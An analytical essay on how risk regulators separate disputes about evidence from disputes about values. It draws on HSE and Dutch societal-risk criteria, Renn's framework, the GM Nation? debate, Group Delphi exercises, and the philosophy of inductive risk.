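HSE's limits for the risk of death look like technical findings. It sets the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who face a danger because society as a whole benefits from it. For both groups, HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

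Each of these figures reflects a value judgement. A worker who spent forty years at the limit would have about a 4% chance of dying on the job. Allowing workers ten times the risk of their neighbours makes sense if one thinks wages and consent justify the difference. Someone who thinks poorer people take dangerous work because they have little choice might want the two limits to be equal. HSE supports the one-in-a-million figure by comparing it with the background risk of death, about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime, and with the risks of using electricity, which kills a few people and saves many more. These comparisons show that the risk is small, but not whether a company may impose even a small risk on a neighbour who gets nothing in return.

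HSE acknowledges that its boundaries for tolerable risk reflect the value preferences of the people it consults, and that the figures are guidelines it may adapt to public concern. It also says that the upper limits "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better. In 1999–2000, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming and related work.

The limits originated in a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE recalls in the document it wrote in response that Layfield thought "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

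### One plant under two criteria

Limits on individual risk do not account for how many people a single accident could kill. To show this, engineers use a curve that plots the yearly chance of an accident killing N or more people against N. Regulators can then draw a line on the same chart and check whether a plant's curve crosses it.

In the Netherlands the line came from the Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), a decree in the official gazette on the danger that sites with hazardous substances pose to their surroundings. It gave comparison values of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident killing ten or more people, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. A single formula fits all three:

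F = 10⁻³ / N²

where F is the yearly chance of the accident.

HSE set only one point. It regards an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. For other numbers of deaths it refers readers to a separate study of ways to extend the criterion. A simple way is to let the permitted chance fall in proportion to the number of deaths, so that an accident twice as deadly must be half as likely. This gives

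F = 10⁻² / N

which equals 1 in 5,000 when N is 50.

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people. The Dutch formula gives a guide value of 10⁻³ / 10,000, or 1 in 10 million, so the plant's risk is 100 times the guide value. The extended British formula gives a limit of 10⁻² / 100, or 1 in 10,000, so the risk is a tenth of the limit. Two inspectors could therefore agree on the plant's condition and on every probability and still report opposite results.

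| Deaths in one accident | Dutch guide value, per year | British benchmark extended by 1/N, per year | British figure divided by Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

The gap widens because the formulas raise N to different powers. The exponent expresses how much worse one large accident is than several small ones with the same total deaths. Suppose Plant A has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing ten people, and Plant B has a 1 in a million chance of killing 100. Each will kill one person every 10,000 years on average. Under the 1/N line, both are 100 times below the limit. Under the Dutch line, Plant A is at the guide value and Plant B is at ten times that value.

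Many people share this aversion to disasters. Renn points out that the public would reject a country's yearly road deaths far more strongly if they all happened at one moment. One can defend the attitude, since a disaster may destroy a whole neighbourhood and overwhelm its hospitals. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, by the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), accordingly treats the risk of many deaths at once as a measure of social disruption. But the hundredth victim of an explosion loses no more than the victim of a car crash, and money spent on preventing the rare explosion might have prevented more deaths on the roads. Renn discusses the road example among common patterns in how people misjudge losses, but it remains open whether the aversion is a value that regulators should respect or an error they should correct.

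Most of the disagreement about this plant comes from how high each country set its line, rather than from the exponent. At 50 deaths, the one point HSE fixed, the Dutch line is already 500 times stricter, and the difference in exponents only doubles that ratio by 100 deaths. If the British benchmark were extended by 1/N² instead, the limit for 100 deaths would be 1 in 20,000, and the plant would still pass. The height of the line was also a choice. Under the Dutch transport rules in Staatsblad (2013), it is ten times higher, at 1 in 10,000 for ten deaths, although that limit applies to each kilometre of a route and so is not strictly comparable.

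The two criteria also have different legal roles, which makes the countries look further apart than they are. The Dutch figure was a guide value, not a hard limit. An authority deciding on a permit or a building plan had to compare the risk with that value, consult the regional fire service and explain its decision, including how people nearby could get to safety. It could approve a plant that exceeded the value if it justified doing so. The British figure is a limit, but a plant below it must still reduce its risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE is also much stricter about new housing near an existing plant. It generally advises against a development if the risk to a hypothetical resident is above 10 in a million a year, partly because refusing permission costs little compared with making an existing site safer.

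The Netherlands has since changed its method. Under the Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, the limit on individual risk is still one in a million a year, but for accidents with many victims the rules now define "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. According to the infrastructure ministry's 2026 draft decree, *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, the edge of such an area usually lies where the heat, blast or toxic dose reaching a person indoors would hit a set value, regardless of how likely the accident is. Inside the area, the local authority must take the risk of many deaths into account before it allows new buildings.

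The ministry explains that the old method expressed safety as an abstract curve, produced by a complex calculation. Authorities can now consider measures that would not have changed the curve, such as turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the hazard. South Holland, the province that contains the port of Rotterdam, still uses the old line to identify places where the risk of many deaths is elevated, and the province's *Handreiking externe veiligheid* (2024) sets out the extra points that planners must address there. Elsewhere, councils still have to decide how much worse a disaster is than deaths in separate accidents, but they may now do so case by case, without a number.

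### Disagreement over values and over options

People who share the same values can still argue fiercely about what to do. Suppose two health ministers both want as few smoking deaths as possible. One favours a ban, and the other favours a high tax because a ban would encourage smuggling. They disagree about the uncertain effects of each policy. A dispute can be tested by describing the result of each option as if it were certain and asking people to rank the results. If the ministers rank them alike, they differ only about the means. If one would accept more deaths in return for more freedom, the dispute is normative.

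Taebi and colleagues observe that people who all want a "sustainable" energy system may understand sustainability differently, and that people who agree on a list of values may rank them differently.

People with different values can also settle on the same option. After a flood in 1953, the Dutch planned to dam several estuaries, as they had already done with the Zuiderzee, an inland sea whose fishing villages lost their access to open water. When they came to the Eastern Scheldt, many people objected that a dam would destroy the estuary's ecology and local livelihoods. According to Taebi and colleagues, long analysis and negotiation led to a movable barrier that stays open in normal conditions and closes when safety requires it. The barrier cost much more than a dam would have, but it gave each side most of what it wanted, so they didn't have to agree on how to weigh human safety against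 ecology and livelihoods.

That solution depended on engineering and on a country rich enough to pay. Taebi and colleagues use "normative uncertainty" for situations in which the options are incompatible but each partly defensible, or in which none is fully defensible. This differs from Renn's normative ambiguity because a single official can face such a dilemma without disagreeing with anyone. Taebi and colleagues also cite work suggesting that more research can worsen a controversy over values.

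### Whether existing standards settle the question

An engineer at the plant might find this discussion unnecessary because the tolerable level of risk can be looked up. On this view, the legal limit that ministers approved and people's everyday choices to drive and heat their homes with gas already show how much danger is tolerable.

HSE's benchmark of 50 deaths comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived beside a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE then used that level as a standard for other major industrial sites, but it warns that the standard may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

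But a resident of Canvey Island could have rejected the ministers' judgement without making any factual mistake. What people put up with also depends on their alternatives. Someone may rent a flat beside a refinery because they can't afford to live elsewhere, and still think the risk unfair. The same person may ride a motorcycle and object to a much smaller risk from a chemical plant, so a regulator who wants to follow people's choices must first decide which choices are comparable. Renn writes that what society should tolerate "can never be derived from looking at the evidence alone", and this applies to evidence of past behaviour too.

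The legal version of the objection is stronger. A limit in law does settle what the operator has to do, even for people who voted against it. Firms can plan, and officials can treat similar plants alike. Those who lose the vote have a reason to comply, but they have no reason to change their minds, and they may campaign for a different limit. HSE expects such changes, writing that what is unacceptable in one society may be tolerable in another, and that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war.

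Public opinion can also lead regulators to depart from their usual standard when the risk has not changed. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Officials then consulted the public on licensing companies that run such activities. They noted that deaths had been rare and that Britain normally reserved licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear installations. The public still wanted licensing, and the rules came into force in 1996. HSE said this was because society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people on adventures.

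## Who judges each kind of dispute, and how

The officials who consulted the public after the Lyme Bay deaths already knew how rare such deaths were. They lacked a standard of care, so they asked the people who would live under it what it should be. Renn recommends a similar division of work in the 2005 white paper, with experts judging what the evidence means and officials organising the debate about values. He applies this to disputes about evidence, disputes about values, and disputes about both.

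### Three cases

In an interpretative dispute, people share the relevant values and agree on how much risk is tolerable, but they read the evidence differently. Renn would leave this judgement to those with most expertise in assessing the risk and the public's concerns about it. Once they agree on a reading, they can place the risk on the traffic light chart, because its boundaries are already set. They may suggest ways to reduce the risk, but he does not want them to choose between the options. He admits that experts may find it extremely difficult to agree, and suggests using the exceedance curve to show where they still differ. EFSA and the EMA tried to settle their differences over bisphenol A but could not, and produced a joint report explaining why.

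When the evidence is clear but people disagree about values, as with smoking, risk managers organise a "discourse", Renn's word for a discussion with rules about who takes part and how they reach a conclusion. The conclusion is an agreement among the participants and does not bind the government.

In the third case, people dispute both, so assessors first look for common ground on the evidence and managers then seek agreement on values. Renn's example is climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, worked out a common description of the risks and their uncertainties. Governments then had to decide how much to spend on preventing climate change and how much on limiting the damage. In practice the two stages are not fully separate, since governments approve the summaries of the panel's reports line by line, but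 the work roughly follows the order he describes.

The table sets out the three cases. The last column is partly interpretation, because Renn arranges most of his tools by complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity.

| Dispute | Who acts | What they receive | What they produce | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence disputed, values shared | Assessors | Study results and an agreed boundary for tolerable risk | A position for the risk on the chart | Group Delphi, a structured expert workshop |
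| Values disputed, evidence clear | Risk managers, with affected groups | An agreed estimate and a study of people's concerns | A judgement on whether the risk is tolerable | Round table or citizen panel |
| Both disputed | Assessors, then risk managers | Contested studies, then the assessors' common description | An agreed description, then a judgement | Group Delphi, then a citizen forum |

### One body or two

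Assessors are responsible for risk characterisation and managers for risk evaluation. In characterisation, Renn asks scientists to compile estimates and remaining uncertainties, compare the risk with others, point out where its burden falls unfairly, and suggest levels that might be tolerable. Managers then weigh this information against the benefits and political priorities.

He insists on separating these two functions but does not mind if one organisation performs both. He even thinks it may be wise for assessors and managers to do the two steps together, since each depends on the other. An official who did both jobs in one afternoon would satisfy him if she could say which of her reasons were evidence and which were values. (Some scholars doubt that anyone can fully do this.)

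According to Renn, American regulators tend to combine the two steps in one organisation, while Europeans tend to keep them apart, especially for food. With bisphenol A, for example, EFSA gave its opinion and the European Commission and member states decided on the ban, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration both reviews the toxicology and makes the rules. Renn sees good reasons for both arrangements and takes no side. One argument for separation is that assessors have less reason to bias their estimates if they will not have to defend the cost of a ban. Assessors who work beside the managers, however, are more likely to study the question the decision depends on.

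### Group Delphi

In an ordinary Delphi exercise, experts fill in a questionnaire separately, see how the whole group answered, and revise their responses until the answers stop changing. In a Group Delphi, they also argue with each other. *A Group Delphi on economic perspectives on climate policy measures* (Renn, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The organisers write questions that experts can answer on a numerical scale, and invite experts who hold different views. They divide the experts at random into groups of three or four. Each group fills in the questionnaire together and tries to agree, though members may record a minority vote. Everyone then meets, and where a group has not agreed, the people furthest from the average have to defend their answers. The organisers then reshuffle the groups, which answer the same questions again. They repeat this until the answers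 settle, usually after two or three rounds, and take the final ranges as the best expert estimates. They then send the results to the participants for final comments.

The organisers prefer a square number of experts because of this reshuffling. With 16 people in four groups of four, each new group can take one member from each old group, so nobody meets the same colleague twice. When the team ran a Group Delphi on climate policy in Berlin in May 2024, four of the 16 experts cancelled. The remaining 12 formed three groups of four, so at least two people from each original group had to meet again.

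The experts ranged from "market purists", who opposed almost any state intervention, to advocates of an economy without growth. Their first proposals for subsidising a switch away from fossil-fuel heating ran from nothing to 50% of the cost. By the second round, most of them recommended 10 to 20%. They reasoned that renewable heating would probably save households money in the long run, and that a generous subsidy might raise prices and create more demand than the market could meet. The experts changed their proposals after hearing these claims about what a subsidy would do.

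The economists did not converge on how often public canteens should serve only vegetarian or vegan food, with answers ranging from one day a week to seven. The market purists opposed state interference with diners' choices, while others thought a meatless canteen served the public good. Economists have no special authority on that question, and the organisers could fairly have left it out. But a failure to converge, especially after two mornings online, is only a hint that a dispute is about values.

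Renn and colleagues say that the method is meant to compare positions, not to be read as a vote. They deliberately included two market purists and two opponents of growth, although both camps are minorities among economists, so an average of the 12 answers would be a poor guide to what economists think. The same caution would apply to bisphenol A. Toxicologists could usefully score how likely a rise in Th17 cells is to lead to disease. But if half scored the rise itself as harm and half as a normal response, the average would match neither group's view.

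About two weeks later, the organisers showed the experts' answers on posters to a Citizen Forum of 63 randomly selected people from Berlin and Brandenburg. The citizens discussed which climate measures they thought sensible. Most of the 34 who answered a question about the Delphi results said the results had informed them well. Because the other 29 did not answer, this is weak evidence that the hand-over from experts to citizens worked.

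### The Basle round table

Basle County used a round table to decide where the colours change on the traffic light chart. A Group Delphi would do this badly, because it is suited to expert estimates, such as where a chemical plant lies on the chart. The round table's members agreed on temporary boundaries, which would tighten as safety measures improved.

The time limit probably made agreement easier. An environmentalist could accept a line that seemed too lax without conceding that it was right, and a company could plan around it until it changed. The promise to tighten the lines also made part of the later argument factual, because engineers can say whether a better safety measure has become available.

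Renn lists round tables among the tools for handling uncertainty. In them, the main interest groups negotiate how much extra safety to pay for. For ambiguity he prefers citizen panels, citizen juries and similar methods, because people who are only indirectly affected also have something to contribute. The Basle case suggests that a round table can also handle a dispute over values, at least a local one. Renn notes that trust grows more easily when participants know each other, and that consensus is much harder to reach on subjects such as global change.

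### "GM Nation?"

Britain tried public discussion on a national scale in 2003, when the government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. A government advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, had recommended a wide public debate. The government promised to consider the views of lay people as well as its experts, according to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, who evaluated the debate. It also commissioned separate reviews of the science and the economics.

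*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes the design. Nine workshops in November 2002 explored how people thought about GM crops, so that the public could help to frame the questions. The debate, called "GM Nation?", ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003 under an independent Steering Board whose members held a wide range of views on GM farming. Anyone could attend the public meetings. Six large national meetings drew about 1,000 participants in all, and about 40 others were typically hosted by local authorities or other large organisations. The contractors estimated that there were also more than 600 small local meetings, although Open University teaching material puts the number between 400 and 700. About 20,000 people attended a meeting, and more than 36,500 filled in a questionnaire.

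The organisers expected the open meetings to attract people who already had strong opinions. As a check, they recruited 77 members of the public into ten closed groups, which met twice. In the two weeks between meetings, the participants read about GM crops and kept diaries.

Most of the questionnaire responses were hostile to GM crops. *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), published by the anti-GM campaign site GMWatch, reprints part of the Steering Board's analysis. In a sample of 2,045 written answers, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 13% wanted more research first. Only 8% of all respondents were happy to eat GM food. The journalist McCarthy reported an industry group's allegation that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. The board's chairman rejected this. The board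 had checked a random sample of 200 forms for copied answers and found three with an identical list of questions.

Even without an organised campaign, the people who chose to respond differed from the public. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared the forms with a representative survey of 1,363 people and found considerable ambivalence in the country alongside outright opposition. In its summary, *GM Food*, the polling company Ipsos reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither.

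The two groups were closer on the risks than on the benefits. On the forms, 93% agreed that too little was known about the long-term health effects of GM food, compared with 85% in the survey. But only 13% on the forms thought GM crops could benefit developing countries, compared with 56% in the survey. A minister who read only the forms would have had a roughly accurate view of the public's concerns but would have greatly underestimated how many people saw potential benefits.

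The closed groups were meant to show what ordinary people would think after learning more. The Steering Board concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with the subject, which Times Higher Education reported under the headline *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*. That conclusion rests largely on 77 people who took part over two weeks. Newcomers to the subject also became more willing than committed opponents to accept some long-term benefits.

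The budget did not cover an evaluation, so the evaluators offered to assess the debate without payment. Rowe and colleagues found that participants enjoyed the national meetings and generally thought them fair. But the debate had too little time and money, its aims were unclear, and its participants were not very representative. It had only a minor influence on policy, and the government's later decisions followed other concerns, with no clear input from the results. A parliamentary committee called the exercise "an opportunity missed" and criticised its funding, according to the GMWatch news report *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003).

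The timing of the evidence made the debate harder. The science and economic reviews came out in July, when the debate was more than half over, and the results of three years of farm trials were not due until October. In Renn's third case, assessors agree on the evidence before anyone debates the values, but here many people had to judge the crops before the trial results were available.

The debate did show ministers what people objected to. Large majorities of respondents thought that the technology was driven by profit and interfered unacceptably with nature, so a reassuring safety study would not have answered their objections. But the debate did not settle whether farmers should grow the crops, and nobody had agreed beforehand how its results would count against the two reviews. In a talk to policymakers the following year, *Perceptions and Public Policy*, Pidgeon (2004) asked how they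 should choose when science, economics and public debate conflict. Still, 77% of respondents to the representative survey considered such debates very or fairly useful for other new technologies.

### Two answers for interpretative disputes

Renn gives two answers about who should handle interpretative ambiguity. In the first, assessors settle it. But when he later matches each kind of risk problem with a strategy, he groups interpretative and normative ambiguity together and prescribes a "participative discourse", open to the wider public, for both. Under the first answer, toxicologists would decide whether a raised Th17 count is harmful, but under the second, a citizens' jury might.

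Read most charitably, the second answer applies only to mixed disputes. Renn gives it for his third case, in which groups in society interpret the risk information differently and also dispute what to protect. A disagreement among experts about one result is closer to what he calls a complex problem, for which he recommends Delphi exercises and other expert methods. Another passage supports this reading. In it, Renn would let the assessment team dominate when the only ambiguities are different interpretations of an established scientific result, and have managers lead when major uncertainties remain and people differ widely about what the results mean for society.

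On this reading, a dispute can start with the assessors and pass to the managers if the assessors cannot settle it, which is roughly what happened with bisphenol A. The drawback is that the procedure then depends partly on who is arguing, even though the question, such as whether a change in a mouse's spleen counts as harm, stays the same when newspapers take it up. In 1999, Klinke and Renn sorted conflicts by who was arguing. Renn later began to sort them by subject.

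### Sending a dispute to the wrong place

The most common mistake is probably to order more studies to settle a dispute about values. Renn cites surveys in which people doubted that rich countries with plenty of food needed GM crops at all. They also worried about industrial farming, tampering with nature and losing control over what they ate. Renn writes that scientific risk assessment cannot address these concerns. Britain's farm trials measured how growing GM crops affected farmland wildlife. The results mattered to anyone who objected because of wildlife, but 84% of those who filled in a "GM Nation?" form called the technology an unacceptable interference with nature, and evidence that wildlife was thriving would not have changed that.

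The opposite mistake is to negotiate over something that evidence could settle. Suppose a mediator asked EFSA and the BfR to split the difference between their factors for converting an animal's dose of bisphenol A to a human one, taking EFSA's 0.0155 and the top of the BfR's range, 1.55. The ordinary average, about 0.78, would raise EFSA's limit to roughly 8 nanograms per kilogram. The geometric mean, which suits numbers this far apart, is 0.155 and would give a limit of about 1.6. The limit would change fivefold with the method of averaging, and neither method would show how mice and people process the chemical, as better blood measurements would.

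Renn guards against this second mistake by proposing that any group may raise a concern, but that people with relevant knowledge or experience should judge how much a hazard affects it. He thinks it is wrong to give an intuitive estimate the same standing as one from systematic observation.

Many disputes need both kinds of treatment. The 18% who would accept GM crops only without cross-contamination raised a question that field researchers could partly answer by measuring how far pollen travels. Deciding how much stray pollen an organic farmer should have to tolerate requires a discussion about values. Someone has to separate these questions before assigning them.

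Renn has a screening board of assessors, risk managers and important interest groups sort each risk before the assessment begins, and the board can re-sort it as evidence comes in. He reports the criticism that his scheme ties each type of risk too rigidly to one type of discussion, and replies that it is a general orientation. The board's members will also have a stake in how a risk is classified. A company that expects experts to approve its product will want to call the problem complex, while its opponents will want to call it ambiguous so that more people get a say. Renn accepts that the board may fail to agree, and writes that the only possible compromise may then be a detailed worst-case analysis of how to monitor the risk, detect harm in time and remove its source.

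## Whether the two kinds can be kept apart

Renn's procedure sends disputes about evidence to assessors and disputes about values to risk managers, so someone has to be able to tell the two kinds of dispute apart, and his own texts do not make this easy.

### A definition that shifts

Renn's strict definition of interpretative ambiguity covers only rival readings of the same result. His looser one, "ambiguity on evidence but not on values", comes nine pages later in the white paper and also covers ordinary uncertainty. This affects what he asks assessors to do, which is to base their judgement on the best models of epistemic uncertainty and the best description of aleatory uncertainty. That is good advice for people who lack knowledge, but it will not help two toxicologists who agree on every probability and disagree about whether extra brain activity is an injury.

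Elsewhere in the white paper, Renn uses the term in a way that brings in values. In a passage on how people judge risks, he mentions choices with "interpretative ambiguity as to what constitutes a 'right' answer" and groups them with hard trade-offs that people often settle by following their feelings. He also writes that ambiguity in general arises when people cannot agree on the values, priorities, assumptions or boundaries to use in defining possible outcomes.

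Klinke and Renn's 2006 article comes closest to a consistent account, because it bases both kinds of ambiguity on differing criteria or norms. On that account, the toxicologists have different criteria for harm, and two ministers who disagree about smoking have different criteria for how much harm is tolerable, so both disputes involve values.

IRGC's 2017 revised introduction to the framework, by Marie-Valentine Florin and Marcel Bürkler, uses neither label. In it, ambiguity results from divergent perspectives on a risk, "including the likelihood and severity of potential adverse outcomes". The word "likelihood" changes what counts as ambiguity. Two engineers who calculate different odds that a dam will fail have no accepted result to interpret, so their disagreement would not have counted in 2005. It does under the new wording, although the same introduction has a separate category, uncertainty,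 for missing or unclear data.

The introduction still includes the older idea but doesn't name it. A box on growing crops for energy describes people who look at the same scientific data and see either a threat to food supplies or a new source of income. Leaving out the subdivision may not mean rejecting it, since the introduction is short and its acknowledgements state that the fundamental concepts are the same as in 2005. But the omission matters for procedure, because the introduction recommends a wide debate, including civil society, for every risk in which ambiguity dominates. A reader would not learn that Renn had once left some of these disputes to assessors.

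### Johansen and Rausand's alternative

In *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment* (2014), Johansen and Rausand call the categories of interpretative and normative ambiguity vague and argue that each can give rise to the other. For example, someone who distrusts the chemical industry may be quicker to see damage in a blood test, and someone who sees damage may then demand a stricter limit. They also find the word "interpretative" superfluous, since all ambiguity involves interpretation.

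They mainly object that IRGC's definition starts from finished results, so it cannot explain how ambiguity gets into an assessment. By the time results exist, analysts have decided where the system ends, which accidents to model and how to measure harm. If one team reports a plant's risk as the yearly chance of death for its nearest neighbour, and another reports the expected number of deaths in the whole town, each has made a choice about what matters before anyone has a result to interpret.

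Johansen and Rausand define ambiguity as the existence of multiple interpretations of the basis, content and implications of risk information. They name three sources of ambiguity and suggest what to do when one dominates.

| Source | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | A statement has two or more possible meanings | Rewrite the assessment with the people who will use it, then let the responsible official decide |
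| Contextual | Analysts can reasonably start from different premises and describe the risk differently | Compare the descriptions under different criteria, with experts and affected groups |
| Normative | People bring conflicting values to any stage of the assessment | Hold a wider deliberation and use the analysis to discuss trade-offs |

A report that a valve "failed" is linguistically ambiguous if the valve could have stuck open or shut. Contextual ambiguity arises if one team studies only the area inside the factory fence and another includes the road that the tankers use. Johansen and Rausand do not think analysts should always try to remove contextual ambiguity, because an official may learn more from several descriptions than from one.

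They support their point about timing with checklists of 30 tasks in an assessment, from defining its purpose to comparing the results with official criteria. They mark 15 tasks as possible sources of normative ambiguity, and nine of these come before the evaluation stage. But they mark 25 of the 30 tasks with more than one source of ambiguity, and they call normative ambiguity a special variant of contextual ambiguity, so their categories overlap about as much as IRGC's. They also leave out whether a risk is tolerable, because they think this depends on everything else the decision-maker wants. Most of what Renn calls normative ambiguity therefore falls outside their scheme, and the scheme supplements his distinction more than it replaces it.

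### Stirling's matrix

Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, sorts gaps in knowledge by whether the problem lies with the probabilities or the outcomes.

| | Outcomes unproblematic | Outcomes problematic |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities unproblematic** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities problematic** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Ambiguity can therefore exist without any doubt about what will happen. Stirling points out that it applies even to outcomes that have already occurred. After an oil spill, for instance, everyone may accept the counts of dead seabirds and lost fishing jobs and still disagree about how bad the spill was, or whether the jobs belong in the account at all. (Unknown probabilities, the sense of "ambiguity" that Renn's footnote attributes to Stirling, belong under "uncertainty" in this matrix.)

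The matrix separates ambiguity from uncertainty more clearly than the 2017 introduction does, but it does not separate Renn's two kinds of ambiguity. In slides for a workshop on genetic modification, Stirling (2016) lists the questions "what is benefit or harm?" and "how fair?" together beside the ambiguity cell. Renn would call a dispute over the first interpretative and a dispute over the second normative. Stirling has less need to separate them because he mainly wants to show that an assessment that multiplies one set of probabilities by one set of outcomes cannot handle either.

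Johansen and Rausand object that Stirling's scheme, by giving ambiguity a separate cell, implies that some other risks have a single objective description. Stirling partly answers this by calling the scheme a heuristic, "not a taxonomy", and by noting that its four conditions typically occur together. He still thinks that ordinary risk assessment works for familiar, well-understood systems.

### Normative uncertainty

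Taebi, Kwakkel and Kermisch's rival notion, normative uncertainty, covers an official who cannot find a fully defensible option even if nobody else disagrees. Taebi and colleagues divide it into four categories:

- *Evolutionary*: nobody knows which moral norms people will apply in the future.
- *Theoretical*: ethical theories give different answers.
- *Conceptual*: people rank or understand values differently.
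- *Epistemic*: knowledge is incomplete or open to several interpretations, and the gap has moral consequences.

They illustrate the theoretical category with rice farming in the Mekong Delta. Farmers behind high dikes can grow three crops a year. Those behind lower dikes usually grow two, because their fields flood from late August, and they have to find other work until the water goes down. A government that wants the largest harvest would support the three-crop farmers, who are already better off. One that gives priority to the poorest would support the two-crop farmers. A single minister could accept all the facts and still be torn between the two policies.

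Taebi and colleagues place both of Renn's kinds of ambiguity in the epistemic category. They mention different interpretations of the same result and disputes over acceptable risk in one sentence, and a note identifies these as Renn's interpretative and normative ambiguity. The note adds that interpretative ambiguity also has normative implications, such as who would bear the risk. This is true but does little to show that the two kinds are inseparable, because almost any fact can have such implications. A rainfall forecast may affect who gets flooded, but meteorologists can still argue about it without arguing about fairness.

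Taebi and colleagues' example of the discount rate, which economists use to convert future damage into a present value, is more troubling for the distinction. They report that William Nordhaus uses 5.5% a year and favours adapting to climate change later, while Nicholas Stern uses 1.4% and favours large cuts in emissions now. At Nordhaus's rate, $1 million of damage a hundred years from now counts as about $4,700 today, compared with about $249,000 at Stern's. Both economists could accept the same forecast of the damage, but an official who sees only the two present values will probably think they disagree about how much harm climate change will do.

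Taebi and colleagues call their categories a pragmatic heuristic and accept that they overlap. They also treat the choice between "uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as largely a matter of words, which overlooks a practical difference. Renn's "ambiguity" implies that people disagree and may need a hearing, whereas a minister could try to settle a private moral doubt alone. But normative uncertainty covers situations that Renn's scheme misses, such as when a generation agrees to build a flood barrier and its grandchildren condemn the damage to wildlife.

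### Inductive risk

The discount rate is an explicit number that an official can ask about. Philosophers of science have argued that value judgements also enter when a scientist simply answers yes or no. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The chance of error in such a decision is now known as *inductive risk*.

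A small calculation shows how it works. Suppose an assessor has to say whether a chemical is a hazard, and the evidence gives a probability p that it is. Let C be the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from missing a real hazard, and assume that a correct answer costs nothing. If the assessor says yes, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If the assessor says no, it is pL. Saying yes is therefore better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives

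p > C / (C + L)

Suppose p is 0.05. An assessor who thinks missing a hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm has L = 9C and a threshold of 1 in 10, and so answers no. A colleague who thinks it is 99 times as bad has a threshold of 1 in 100 and answers yes. They interpret every study the same way and reach the same probability, but a journalist who hears only their answers will report that the experts disagree about the evidence.

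Agreement can be just as misleading. If one assessor puts the probability at 0.02 with L = 99C and another at 0.2 with L = 9C, both will say yes even though their probability estimates differ by a factor of ten.

The example also shows a weakness in asking whether a feasible study would end a dispute. The two assessors had the same knowledge but disagreed because they weighed the possible errors differently. Yet if a new study raised p from 0.05 to 0.5, both would say yes, and their dispute would seem to have come from missing knowledge. Their different weightings led to different verdicts only because the outcome was uncertain. At a probability of 0 or 1, they would have agreed however they weighed the errors. This may be partly why, as Renn observes, uncertainty makes ambiguity more likely. Anyone trying to classify a dispute should therefore ask the experts for their probabilities as well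 as their verdicts.

In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. She argued that scientists also run inductive risks when they choose a significance level, classify what they see under a microscope or pick a model to interpret the data. The usual 5% level, for example, limits false alarms but not missed effects. A scientist who follows the convention accepts a way of weighing the two errors, perhaps without noticing. Stirling likewise complains that risk assessors systematically neglect missed effects.

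### Reporting the probability

Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 by denying that scientists need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report p and let whoever has to act supply C and L. In the example, both assessors would report 5%, and the people responsible for weighing the errors would have the argument instead. This fits Renn's separation of assessors from managers well, but it suggests that the separation will fail if managers insist on a yes or no.

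Rudner had foreseen this reply. A scientist who reports that p is 0.05 has accepted a hypothesis about p, and could be wrong about that too. Gregor Betz proposed in 2013 that scientists can avoid this problem by hedging. They might say that the probability lies between 1% and 20%, or only that nobody can rule the hazard out. If they hedge enough, no reasonable person will doubt the claim, however harmful an error would be. This seems right, but such a hedged claim may be of little use. An official whose threshold is 10% cannot tell from a range of 1% to 20% whether to act.

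Douglas's argument about earlier choices is harder to answer. Suppose researchers feed a chemical to 50 rats and compare them with 50 others. The pathologist finds tumours in two of the unexposed rats and six of the exposed ones, and four more exposed rats have growths that may or may not be tumours. The tumour rate is 8 percentage points higher in the exposed rats if the doubtful growths are left out, and 16 points higher if they are counted. A pathologist who is mainly afraid of missing a hazard has a reason to count them, and that choice will affect the p-value calculated later.

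The pathologist could report both figures, and probably should. But an assessment with ten such choices, each with two options, has 1,024 possible versions. In a 2010 article in *Nature*, Stirling looked at 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. Together, they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. An official who read only one of them would have seen a precise number and missed most of the disagreement.

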